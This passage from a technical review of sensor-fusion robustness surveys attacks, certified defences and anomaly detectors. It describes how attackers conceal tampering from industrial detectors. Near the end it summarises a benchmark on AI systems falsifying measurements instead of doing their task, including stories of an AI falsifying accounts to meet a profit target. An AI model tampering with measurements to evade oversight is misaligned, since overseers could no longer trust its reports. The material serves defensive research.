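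Training attacks each input in turn and teaches the odd-one-out network to identify which one was attacked. The attacks use full knowledge of the defence in both training and tests. The parts that extract features from each input stay fixed, so on the road data only about 3 per cent of the parameters need adversarial training. The table shows average precision for detecting cars, where 100 is perfect. One depth map comes from lidar and the other from a pair of cameras.

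| Model | No attack | Camera image attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Kim and Ghosh's method, adapted to attacks | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Learned weights for each input, with adversarial training | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Model without the attacked input | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

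Odd-one-out fusion performs almost as well as a model that never receives the false input, because it correctly identifies the attacked input 94 to 98 per cent of the time. On the kitchen videos, where the three inputs share less information, it does so only 73 to 89 per cent of the time. This fits the proofs about redundancy, because a false sensor is easier to find when the others measure the same thing.

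The road inputs are less independent than the table implies. A stereo depth map is computed from camera images, so tampering with a real camera could falsify both the image and the depth map. Two of the three inputs would then be false, a case Yang, Lin and colleagues did not test. The kitchen data have the same weakness, because software calculates the motion input from the video. An object designed to falsify both camera and lidar readings would also break the assumption that only one input is false. With only two sensors, a disagreement alone is not enough to identify the false one.

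### Reliance on a preferred sensor

A fusion model often relies mainly on the sensor that is easiest to learn from. Once that sensor gives good predictions, training does little to improve the model's use of the others. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) shows how this reliance makes the model vulnerable.

They consider a classifier that adds up a contribution from each sensor. Let M be the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. To change the decision by altering only sensor i, an attacker needs a change with a Euclidean length of at least

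M / (cᵢτᵢ).

Here cᵢ is the weight of sensor i in the decision, and τᵢ limits how quickly the features from that sensor can change as its input changes. With M = 6, an attacker must change the sound by at least 1 if it has c = 3 and τ = 2, and the video by at least 4 if it has c = 1 and τ = 1.5. The sound is then the easier target because the model gives it more weight and its features are more sensitive.

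Lowering the weight of the preferred sensor may not help, since M also depends on that sensor. Yang, Wei and colleagues therefore train in two steps. They first train the model to tell the classes apart better using its less reliable sensor. Then they hold the rest of the network constant and adjust the sensor weights to increase the smallest change that could alter the decision.

They tested this on video clips with sound, using attacks that made small changes throughout one of the two inputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

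| Training | No attack | Video attacked | Sound attacked | Video missing | Sound missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 61.6 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Adversarial | 65.6 | 63.2 | 36.9 | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| Balanced | 75.8 | 68.2 | 32.7 | 56.0 | 59.1 |
| Balanced and adversarial | 76.2 | 69.8 | 46.4 | 54.7 | 62.6 |

The ordinary model depends heavily on sound. Balancing makes it work much better without sound and also raises its accuracy on clean data, which most defences lower. Against an attack on the sound, adversarial training alone works slightly better than balancing alone, and combining the two works best.

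Even the best model is less accurate with false sound (46.4 per cent) than with no sound (62.6 per cent), so switching off the attacked sensor would be better than continuing to use it, if the system could identify it. The benefit of balancing also depends on the network's design. In a transformer that mixes sound and video throughout, the researchers could apply only the first step, which raised accuracy under the sound attack from 22.8 to 23.7 per cent and slightly lowered it under the video attack.

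### Recent fusion models

Newer fusion models still have these weaknesses. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, 2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar to detect objects in three dimensions or estimate depth. Even moderate attacks on the camera caused severe errors in both tasks. Zhou concludes that fusion does not guarantee robustness and describes a clear asymmetry in how the models respond to attacks. Heavy reliance on the camera could explain this asymmetry. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, also lists the fragility of sensor fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

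Zhou recommends that future models estimate the reliability of each sensor, check whether the sensors agree, and keep working in a reduced mode when one becomes unusable. Reliability estimates have already helped with ordinary failures, as in the scene-labelling model described earlier. Attacks are harder to handle, because an attacker can design false readings that make a bad sensor look reliable.

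## Certified defences

Researchers can test adversarial training only against attacks they know, and a better attack may still succeed. A *certificate* is a proof that changing up to a stated number of inputs cannot alter a given prediction, so it holds against every attack within that limit, known or not. Most certified defences against sparse attacks make many predictions from different parts of the input and take a vote, so that a few bad inputs can corrupt only some of the votes.

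### Voting over random subsets

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) run a classifier many times on the same input, each time keeping a few randomly chosen values and blanking the rest. The final prediction is the class that the classifier outputs most often. They train the classifier on inputs blanked in the same way.

Suppose a system has 20 sensors and each vote uses four of them. There are 4,845 ways to choose four sensors from 20, and 3,876 of these leave out any given sensor. One bad sensor can therefore influence only the other 969 votes, or 20 per cent. Two bad sensors can influence 36.8 per cent, because 3,060 subsets contain neither of them. With d inputs, h of them kept for each vote and k of them bad, the general formula is

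share of votes affected = 1 − choose(d − k, h) / choose(d, h),

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a.

In the worst case, every affected vote moves from the leading class to a single rival. The leading class is certain to win if it still has more than half the votes. Its original share must therefore exceed 70 per cent for the prediction to be certified against one bad sensor, and 86.8 per cent for two. Three bad sensors can influence 50.9 per cent of the votes, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified against them.

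Using fewer sensors for each vote lowers these thresholds, as the next table shows for the same 20 sensors.

| Sensors kept for each vote | Share needed, one bad sensor | Share needed, two bad sensors | Share needed, three bad sensors | Most bad sensors that a unanimous vote can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.695 | 0.784 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.784 | 0.904 | 3 |
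| 4 | 0.70 | 0.868 | impossible | 2 |

Even with one sensor per vote, the limit stays below half of the sensors, as it does for linear systems. But a classifier that receives data from only one or two sensors may make so many mistakes that no class reaches the required share of votes.

Levine and Feizi found this trade-off on handwritten digits with 784 pixels. With five pixels per vote, the system classified 32 per cent of the digits correctly. With 45 pixels, its accuracy was 96.7 per cent and the median certificate covered eight changed pixels. With 100 pixels, accuracy rose to 98.8 per cent but the median certificate fell to four. The loss of accuracy was greater on CIFAR-10 photographs. Keeping 75 of the 1,024 pixels gave an accuracy of 78.3 per cent and a median certificate of seven pixels, while an ordinary network of the same design was 93.0 per cent accurate.

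The certificate is cautious because it assumes that one bad input can change the vote of every subset that contains it. When Levine and Feizi attacked the digit classifier, they had to change 31 pixels in the median case, compared with the certified eight, so the true limit lies somewhere between the two.

### Estimating the vote

With 20 sensors, a computer can evaluate all 4,845 subsets and count the votes exactly. There are far too many ways to choose 45 pixels from 784 to do this, so Levine and Feizi estimate the vote from a random sample. They use 1,000 subsets to identify the leading class and another 10,000 to calculate a lower bound on its share. The bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, so the certificate has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

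A small sample can make a sound prediction impossible to certify. Suppose the model predicts the leading class for 75 of 100 random subsets. The lower bound on that class's share is about 0.67, below the threshold of 0.70. If the model predicts it for 7,500 of 10,000 subsets, the bound is about 0.74, and the prediction can be certified. But the larger sample takes a hundred times as much computation per prediction, which may be too slow for a system that must respond within a fraction of a second.

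### Separate submodels

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) presents *feature partition aggregation*, a form of late fusion that avoids sampling. The method divides the inputs into non-overlapping groups, trains a separate submodel on each group, and combines the submodels' predictions by voting. A bad input can corrupt only the submodel that uses it.

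Suppose nine submodels vote 7 to 2. Each corrupted submodel can take one vote from the leading class and give it to the other, which reduces the lead by two. With two corrupted submodels, the vote is 5 to 4 and the prediction stays the same. With three, it is 4 to 5 and the prediction changes. If the two leading classes have n₁ and n₂ votes, the system tolerates

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

bad inputs. Here t is 1 if a tie would go to the second class and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

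When there are more than two classes, votes for the less popular classes are wasted. So Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested a second round, in which every submodel chooses between the two leading classes. This raised the median certificate on CIFAR-10 from 11 pixels to 13.

A system that estimates a quantity can output the median of the submodels' estimates. Suppose nine submodels estimate a temperature as 18, 19, 19.5, 19.8, 20, 20.2, 20.6, 21 and 25 degrees. The median is 20, and corrupting any two submodels can move it only as far as the third value, 19.5, or the seventh, 20.6. The median gave the same protection with the five thermometers in the first section, but here each estimate can come from a group of different sensors.

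### Sensors compromised before training

An attacker who controls a sensor may have falsified its readings long before the model was in use, so every training example could contain false values. Randomised ablation offers no guarantee in this case because it uses a single classifier for all the votes. False training data from one sensor can change that classifier's parameters and so affect even votes that do not use the sensor.

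With separate submodels, only one submodel trains on a compromised sensor, and the others are exactly the same as they would have been without the attack. A 7 to 2 vote therefore still tolerates two bad inputs, even if the attacker falsifies them both in every training example and in use.

This guarantee assumes that the attacker has not altered the correct answers in the training data, since all the submodels learn from the same answers. Forecasting models may break this assumption, because the correct answer is often a later reading from one of the sensors. Hammoudeh and Lowd also give some theoretical results for altered answers, and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) deals specifically with this attack.

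### How the two methods compare

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with an improved version of randomised ablation on two image datasets and two tabular datasets, one on weather and one on house prices. A temperature estimate counts as correct if it is within 3 degrees of the true value, and a price estimate if it is within 15 per cent. The table shows each method at the setting that gave its best median certificate.

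| Data | Number of inputs | Median certificate, ablation | Median certificate, submodels | Accuracy, ablation (%) | Accuracy, submodels (%) | Speed gain from submodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 10 | 13 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 743 times |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 10 | 12 | 93.1 | 87.2 | 235 times |
| Weather | 128 | 1 | 4 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 3,134 times |
| House prices | 352 | 1 | 3 | 67.2 | 65.5 | 1,082 times |

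When Hammoudeh and Lowd set their method to match ablation's median certificate, it was more accurate than ablation on all four datasets. On the weather data, it was 85.3 per cent accurate with a median certificate of one input.

The speed gain comes from fewer evaluations. On the weather data, 21 submodels each made one prediction, while ablation evaluated 100,000 random subsets. Training can take longer because there are many submodels. It took about ten times as long as for ablation on the two image datasets, but less time on the two tabular ones.

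The comparison on the tables was not quite equal. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method works with any type of submodel, so they used boosted trees, but ablation needed a model that can handle blanked inputs, so they used linear models for it. Their method still had better certificates and accuracy than ablation when they restricted it to linear submodels. A more important limitation is that the tables are not sensor recordings. The inputs include dates, longitudes and floor areas, and they use the tables as a stand-in for data from many separate sources.

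### Different types of input

Plain ablation works poorly when one source supplies many more inputs than another. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied a model that recognises emotions from 108 video frames and 79,380 sound samples. If ablation keeps 3,000 of these inputs at random, an average of about four are video frames, and the number varies from vote to vote.

MMCert instead draws a fixed number of inputs from each source, here five video frames and 1,000 sound samples. A vote is unaffected only if its draw contains no altered inputs from either source. If the attacker changes eight video frames and eight sound samples, 67.5 per cent of the random draws contain no altered frames and 90.4 per cent contain no altered samples. Multiplying these shares gives the share of votes that are unaffected, about 61 per cent. With plain ablation, it is about 54 per cent.

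Against this attack, MMCert guaranteed a correct prediction for more than 40 per cent of the test recordings, and plain ablation for none. The small sample of 100 votes per prediction may explain part of the difference. A prediction is certified only if the leading class is ahead by at least twice the affected share. The required lead is about 0.92 for plain ablation and 0.78 for MMCert. Even if all 100 votes agree, the leading class can be shown to have a share of only slightly more than 0.9 at the test's confidence level of 99.9 per cent.

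MMCert also did better than plain ablation at finding the road in pictures from a camera and a depth sensor. In those tests, it did better when it kept fewer inputs from the source that the attacker could alter more. For the emotion model, certified accuracy was zero when the attacker could change ten inputs in each source, but above 60 per cent when the attacker could only delete ten from each.

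These certificates measure robustness by the number of frames, samples and pixels an attacker changes, not the number of devices the attacker controls. An attacker who takes over the camera can change all 108 video frames and so could corrupt every vote.

### Proofs for ordinary networks

An ordinary network can also be certified without voting. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers by replacing the network with a simpler linear function that never exceeds the correct class's lead. The worst attack on such a function is easy to find, as in the earlier linear example. If the function is still positive under that attack, the real network is safe too.

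The linear function is often too pessimistic to be conclusive. The algorithm then splits the problem into cases according to which pixels the attacker changes, and calculates a tighter bound for each case. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) had already reduced the number of cases by checking larger groups of pixels, chosen so that every possible set of k pixels falls within at least one group. FocusBranch can also start from cases that specify only some of the changed pixels. If it proves that one of these is safe, it can skip all the more specific cases within it.

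The number of cases is still a serious obstacle. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels. With a budget of five pixels, FocusBranch proved 87.2 per cent of the candidate cases for fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9 per cent for convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The best earlier method proved 42.5 and 61.4 per cent. The proofs don't use sampling, and the network keeps its original accuracy. But the tests covered only small images, and a minute or more per prediction is too slow for most live systems.

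Certifying a model against changes to whole sensor channels would mean checking few cases on the wrist device, which has only 15 pairs of channels. But in each case 1,024 readings could take any value, and a linear bound is likely to be very loose over such a wide range.

### Certificates for time series

Most recent certificates for time series limit the size of the change rather than the number of bad sensors. They use randomised smoothing (predicting from many noisy copies of the input), with normally distributed noise. For a classifier with two classes, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the largest certified change, measured as a Euclidean length, as

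σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the noise level, p is the proven share of the leading class and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

This limit is small compared with a typical sensor fault. If the model assigns all 100,000 noisy copies to the same class, the formula gives a limit of about 3.8σ at 99.9 per cent confidence. With heavy noise of one standard deviation on every reading, the certificate covers one reading that is wrong by up to about 3.8 standard deviations. By comparison, the offset on the wrist device's pulse channel in the first section has a length of about 68.

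*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) adapts smoothing to anomaly detectors for multichannel recordings. It measures change by dynamic time warping, which aligns two recordings in time before comparing them, so that a short delay counts as a small change. This suits timing faults better than Euclidean distance does. Under attacks designed for this measure, the method improved the detection score by up to 18.7 per cent compared with ordinary smoothing. However, the certified distance drops to zero if the signal varies too much within the period allowed for alignment.

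Other recent work has similar limits. *TrajRS* (2026) applies smoothing to predictions of where pedestrians will walk, and *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) extends smoothing to models that estimate a quantity. *SAGG* (2026) certifies a fusion model against a change to only one source, but the change must be small. Delattre and colleagues also describe COMMIT, a 2025 method that certifies fusion systems against geometric transformations. None of these certificates covers a sensor that reports arbitrary values for a whole window. Feature partition aggregation does, provided that each submodel receives whole channels.

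### The price of a guarantee

All the voting methods depend on small groups of inputs being informative on their own. Suppose a pipe is leaking whenever its outlet flow is lower than its inlet flow. A submodel that receives only one of the two flow meters cannot detect the leak. If each vote in randomised ablation used four of 20 sensors, only 3.2 per cent of the votes would include both meters. A designer could give both meters to one submodel, but the vote would then need several more pairs of meters.

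Delattre and colleagues tested an extreme case of this problem using pictures and captions that were harmful only in combination. A method like MMCert could not certify any example, whatever share of the inputs it kept. Even in less extreme cases, separating inputs loses some of the relations between them. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that submodels with overlapping inputs are possible, but calculating the best guarantee for them is NP-hard in general.

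Combining the submodels' outputs more effectively may recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Robust Federated Inference*, Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to combine predictions from several models, some of them corrupted. It was 4.7 to 22.2 percentage points more accurate than existing robust methods. These results are experimental and don't certify individual predictions.

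The designer also has to decide what counts as one input. If 20 sensors send their readings through five data loggers, with four sensors on each, a fault in one logger can falsify four channels. If those channels go to four different submodels out of nine, the fault could overturn a 7 to 2 vote. If each submodel instead uses all the sensors on one logger, the fault corrupts only one submodel. A unanimous vote of five then tolerates two bad loggers, including all eight sensors on them. The designer should therefore group sensors that share wiring, power supplies or network connections. Any calculation that mixes channels before they reach the submodels, such as subtracting the average of all electrodes, removes the guarantee.

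Some systems have too few independent sensors for this defence. The wrist device's six channels form only four groups because the three acceleration channels come from one sensor. Skin conductance and temperature are weak predictors of heart rate, so two of the four submodels would give poor estimates even without an attack.

A certificate also does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. Seven of nine submodels can agree on the wrong answer, for example because the training data contained no similar situation. On CIFAR-10, the submodels with the best median certificate misclassified more than a third of the unaltered images. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

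The guarantee holds only if the number of bad inputs stays within the certified limit, and the operator usually does not know how many inputs are bad. According to *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025), robust methods of combining sensors, such as the median, cannot guarantee an accurate result when the number of attacked sensors is unknown. For example, a 7 to 2 vote among nine submodels is safe if at most two are corrupted, but an attacker who corrupted three could have produced the same vote from an honest result of 4 to 5.

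## Detecting and removing a bad channel

An operator who can find the bad sensors can stop using them, and no longer has to guess how many there are. The usual method predicts each channel from the others, flags any large mismatch, works out which sensor caused it, and then either replaces that sensor's readings or runs the model without them. This works well for faults that make one sensor disagree with the rest, but less well against an attacker who keeps the false readings consistent with the untampered ones.

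### Predicting each channel from the others

For each channel i, a model gᵢ learns from fault-free recordings to predict the reading from the other channels. The *residual* is the difference between the reading and the prediction:

eᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − gᵢ(other readings at time t).

The system flags a channel when its residual exceeds a threshold. But a bad channel also spoils the predictions for the good ones. The next table shows this for the five thermometers from the first section, with each reading predicted as the mean of the other four.

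| Thermometer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 20.0 | 20.1 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Prediction | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| Residual | −5.0 | −4.9 | −5.1 | −5.0 | 20.0 |
| Residual without thermometer 5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | – |

With a threshold of one degree, the system flags all five thermometers. To isolate the fault, it can remove the channel with the largest residual, recompute the others, and repeat until no residual exceeds the threshold. Here it stops after removing thermometer 5. If three thermometers falsely read 40, the two accurate ones have the largest residuals, and the procedure removes them instead. As in the proofs for linear systems, identifying a false sensor takes more redundancy than detecting that a fault exists.

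Many detectors use an *autoencoder*, a single network trained on data from normal operation to reproduce all the readings at its output. It tends to reproduce unfamiliar combinations of readings badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the average squared difference between input and output is too large. This average can hide a fault in one channel. With 82 standardised channels, an error of 3 in one of them adds only 9/82, or about 0.11, to the average.

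Once the system has isolated a channel, it can replace its reading with the prediction gᵢ. The prediction is computed from the other channels, so it adds no information, but it keeps the input similar to the training data. A model trained with masked channels can instead receive the fill value used in training.

### False alarms and discarded sensors

Suppose a working channel's residuals are normally distributed and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations. About 0.27 per cent of good readings then cause a false alarm. With hourly readings, that is one false alarm every 15 days for a single sensor, and more than two every hour for the 862 freeway detectors. A threshold of five standard deviations almost eliminates false alarms, but an offset of three standard deviations would then trigger an alarm on only about 2 per cent of readings, compared with 50 per cent at the lower threshold.

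Averaging the residual over several readings helps with both problems. If the errors are independent, averaging 16 readings cuts the standard deviation of the average error to a quarter of that of a single reading, so an offset of the same size is much easier to detect. But detection takes longer, and prediction errors in neighbouring hours are often correlated, which reduces the benefit.

The best threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. Let G be the extra error from discarding a good channel, D the extra error from keeping a bad channel instead of discarding it, and p the probability that the channel is bad. Discarding it lowers the expected error if

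p · D > (1 − p) · G.

D can be negative, because a slightly faulty sensor may still be useful. In MuViS-C, ModernTCN's average heart-rate error was 5.3 beats per minute with a faulty channel left in place and 8.2 with the channel replaced by its average. Across all datasets, the masked transformer's relative error after such a replacement was only 1.034, but that test assumed a perfect detector.

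### Leaving out one device at a time

*Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues, 2023) describes how to detect a false device by its effect on a classifier's output. It uses the same kind of activity data as the ankle attack described earlier, with devices on the chest, wrist and ankle. Its *feature-removable model* can run with any selection of sensors, setting the omitted inputs to zero and scaling up the rest to compensate.

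The model gives each activity its own probability, so several activities can have high probabilities at once. During training, it pays a penalty 20 times as heavy for a low probability on the true activity as for a high probability on a wrong one. If it cannot distinguish two activities without the ankle device, it should therefore output both. The check then works as follows:

1. Run the model with all sensors and note each activity whose probability exceeds a threshold α.
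2. Run it again without one device, and repeat for each of the others.
3. If leaving out a device changes the probability of a noted activity by more than a second threshold β, flag every sensor on that device.

As with the certified defences, the operator should group sensors that share a risk. Here that means grouping them by device, but in other systems it might mean grouping them by computer or by type.

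With suitable thresholds, the method missed fewer than 3 per cent of successful attacks and raised false alarms on no more than 6 per cent of clean windows. Its overall *recall*, the share of attacked sensors that it flagged, was 0.92. Its *precision*, the share of flagged sensors that an attacker had altered, was 0.72. For every 100 attacked sensors, it would flag 92, along with about 36 unaltered ones. The overall recall may be higher than 0.92, because the paper's detailed results show a recall of 1.00 for almost every combination of device and activity, and never below 0.79.

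False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one window in 1,000 contains an attack, 100,000 windows contain 100 attacks. At the error rates above, the method would catch about 97 of them but also raise about 6,000 false alarms. Discarding a device after every alarm would reduce the total error only if keeping a false device did at least 62 times as much harm as discarding a good one. Inspecting the device after an alarm, as Kurniawan and colleagues suggest, makes more sense here.

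On their data, discarding one device did little harm on average. Precision in recognising activities was 0.97 without the ankle device, 0.97 without the wrist device and 0.99 without the chest device, compared with 0.98 for the original model with all three. But precision for climbing stairs fell to 0.71 without the ankle device, and precision for sitting fell to 0.76 without the wrist device. Recall stayed near 0.99, partly because the model may output several activities at once.

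The attacker in these tests knew the model but trained the false signals only to fool the classifier, not to evade the check. Kurniawan and colleagues argue that an attacker can't avoid detection, because false readings that change the result must produce a different output from the one the untampered sensors give alone. This is a good argument when the untampered sensors can rule out the false activity, but otherwise the attack can succeed without creating a large difference. The lowest recall, 0.79, was for attacks that used the wrist device to make standing look like sitting. An attacker who knew about the check could favour such pairs of activities.

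An attacker could also try to make untampered devices look compromised. Precision was only 0.22 when false chest readings made lying down look like bending the knees, because leaving out an untampered device also changed the result. The odd-one-out fusion network described earlier compares inputs in a similar way, but it is trained against attacks designed with the defence in mind.

### Testing a batch of inputs

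Some detectors look for statistical signs of an attack without identifying the altered inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses features from inside the classifier to compare a batch of new images with a set of clean ones. It measures how widely the features spread within each group and how much each image's features vary when it adds slight random noise to the image.

A *permutation test* checks whether the groups differ by more than chance would explain. It repeatedly shuffles all the images into two new groups and recalculates the difference. If the original difference is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the detector raises an alarm. When all the new images are clean and come from the same source as the reference images, this threshold limits false alarms to about 5 per cent of batches.

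On CIFAR-10, the method detected nearly every batch of 50 images altered by Sparse-PGD, with budgets from 10 to 100 pixels. But Sparse-PGD is designed only to fool the classifier. Zhou and colleagues also tested an attack designed to both fool the classifier and evade the detector, making small changes to every pixel. The table shows the percentage of attacked batches that the detectors flagged. The last two columns are for a simpler detector that measures only the spread of the features.

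| Images in batch | Full detector, ordinary attack | Full detector, adaptive attack | Spread only, ordinary attack | Spread only, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 81.8 | 100 | 18.6 |
| 20 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 32.6 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.4 |

The simpler detector is perfect against the ordinary attack but misses most small batches from the adaptive one, so near-perfect detection of a known attack is weak evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who adapts. The full detector does much better against the adaptive attack, but the iterative attacks used to test it ran for only five steps, and a longer search might evade it more often. The paper gives no results for an adaptive attack that changes only a few pixels.

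An attacker can also hide altered inputs among clean ones. The full detector flagged 90 per cent of 50-image batches when 60 per cent of the images were clean, but only 35 per cent of batches when 80 per cent were clean. The altered images had small changes to every pixel.

An alarm from this detector means that the batch differs from the reference data, which can happen for harmless reasons. False alarms could be a serious problem with sensor recordings, because successive windows from one machine resemble each other and may differ from older data just because of the season. The detector also doesn't identify which channel to remove.

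### Concealment in water systems

Industrial sensor data provide stronger evidence against learned detectors. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Erba, Taormina and colleagues studied attackers who disturb a water system and then falsify sensor readings to hide the disturbance. They tested an autoencoder on a simulated water network with 43 sensor variables and on WADI, a real test facility in Singapore with 82 sensors in the part they used.

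Even without concealment, the detector flagged only 60 per cent of the time steps under attack in the simulation and 68 per cent at the facility. It raised false alarms about 1 per cent of the time. Lengthening or shortening the period over which it judged the readings could raise recall, but only with more false alarms.

The table shows how recall changed with the attacker's control and knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge knows the detector's model and thresholds, while one with general knowledge knows only that the detector uses deep learning. An attacker can replay old readings from normal operation without any knowledge of the detector.

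| Sensors the attacker can alter | Attacker's knowledge | Recall, simulation | Recall, test facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Full | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | General | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| All | Replay | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Those on one controller | Full | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Those on one controller | General | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Those on one controller, with no access to other readings | General | 0.39 | 0.45 |
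| Those on one controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Attackers who controlled fewer sensors were usually less able to hide the disturbance, but an attacker with one controller could still hide much of it. Knowledge of the detector made a large difference at the test facility but little in the simulation.

The choice of sensors also mattered. At the facility, an attacker with full knowledge reduced recall to 0.12 by altering four of the 82 sensors. With 15 well-chosen sensors, this attack was as effective as with all 82. For an attacker with general knowledge, altering three well-chosen sensors worked slightly better than altering all 82.

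An attacker who controls every reading can hide almost perfectly by replaying old ones, because the old readings are genuine and agree with each other. If the attacker replays only some of the readings, they can contradict those from the sensors that haven't been tampered with. In the simulation, replaying a chosen subset generally increased the number of alarms until the subset included 40 of the 43 variables. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails if the attacker controls less than 95 per cent of the sensors. There are exceptions, because replaying the sensors on one controller in the same simulation reduced the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.36.

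The attack based on general knowledge also worked against two other types of neural network in the simulation. In a live test at the facility, the detector detected four of five physical disturbances when they were not concealed and none when they were. The attacker altered all the sensors in that test, so it does not confirm the results for an attacker who controls only some of them.

These recall figures are calculated over time steps rather than whole attacks. At a recall of 0.12, the detector still raises an alarm in 12 per cent of the time steps under attack, compared with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and a single alarm could reveal the attack if an operator investigated it. Concealment therefore greatly weakens the detector, but the figures do not show that most attacks would go entirely unnoticed.

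### Checks beyond the readings

A defender can make concealment harder by using information the attacker cannot easily imitate. Erba and colleagues assume the monitoring system only receives data. They note that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually prevent their attack, though it would burden normal operation. Authentication proves which device sent a reading and that nobody changed it on the way. It does not protect against an attacker who controls the device itself or changes what the sensor measures.

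The defender can also test the sensor actively. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li and Vavrek (2026) do this for radiation detectors used in arms-control inspections. They run a detector with many random combinations of settings and record how its output changes. These measurements form a signature that inspectors can use to check another detector of the same type. An attacker replaying a recording would have to match the output for settings they could not predict. However, manufacturing differences and wear can also change the signature.

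Leaving out groups of sensors might also help. An attacker who has taken over one controller cannot directly alter the readings from the others, so an anomaly detector that uses only those readings might still pick up the disturbance. Kurniawan and colleagues tested this kind of comparison only on an activity classifier, and it would fail if the disturbance did not affect the remaining sensors' readings.

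### When every measurement agrees

If an attacker makes every measurement agree on a false result, comparing them cannot reveal the tampering. The defender needs other evidence, such as a record of the actions that led to the measurements. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research test whether a language model can use such a record. They are concerned that an AI system trained to produce good measurements might learn to falsify them instead of doing its task.

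Their four datasets contain text, not sensor recordings. Each example has a description of events, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true outcome hidden from the detector during training. In the simplest dataset, a short computer program may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and whether its description includes the word "diamond". In one case of tampering, the program replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and alters the other two checks, so all three measurements falsely indicate that the diamond is still there.

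The detector can learn from a *trusted set* of simple examples in which every measurement is correct. It also receives a larger untrusted set, in which some measurements are false but nobody has marked which ones. For a factory, the trusted set might be recordings made just after engineers calibrated every sensor.

The researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements from the description. They then try to determine from its internal features whether the outcome really occurred. One method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagree, which suggests failed tampering. They hope the probe will also recognise successful tampering, where all the measurements agree.

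Roger and colleagues measure success as the probability that a detector gives a genuine good outcome a higher score than a falsified one. They compare their results with those of simple training methods and those of a detector trained on the true outcomes, whose performance shows roughly what is achievable.

| Dataset | What the measurements check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a program leaves the diamond in place | Four methods clearly beat simple training |
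| Stories about an AI system with a profit target | What an auditor would find in the company's accounts | The probe for failed tampering was best, but far from perfect |
| Properties of a text | Whether an edited text shows signs of a particular instruction | The probe beat simple training but did not come close to training on true outcomes |
| Correctness of a program | Whether it passes a set of tests | No method beat simple training |

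On the diamond dataset, the paper is inconsistent about whether the four methods came close to a detector trained on true outcomes.

The two weakest results may partly reflect the datasets. Neither the text nor the program dataset includes failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence, so the probe has less to learn from. The language models also predicted the measurements less accurately on these two datasets. If a model can't predict a measurement well, its internal features may not contain the true outcome.

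Even the better results come from artificial examples that the researchers built to include tampering. None of the simulated tampering adapted to the detector, and Roger and colleagues recommend testing against systems that learn to avoid detection. In a physical plant, the record of commands to pumps and valves could serve the same purpose as the text, but an attacker who also falsified that record would remove the evidence this approach relies on.

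## Physical experiments and field records by type of sensor

Most of the attacks described so far changed numbers in a file. To falsify a working sensor's readings from outside, an attacker has to change the light, heat, sound or radio waves that reach it. The sensor's design limits which false readings this can produce and determines how many channels one disturbance reaches. Accidental failures depend on the same physics. Brandt and colleagues note that the common types of fault vary with how a sensor works rather than with the industry that uses it.

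| Sensor | What it measures | Typical failures | Outside disturbances | Reach of one disturbance | Evidence from real hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
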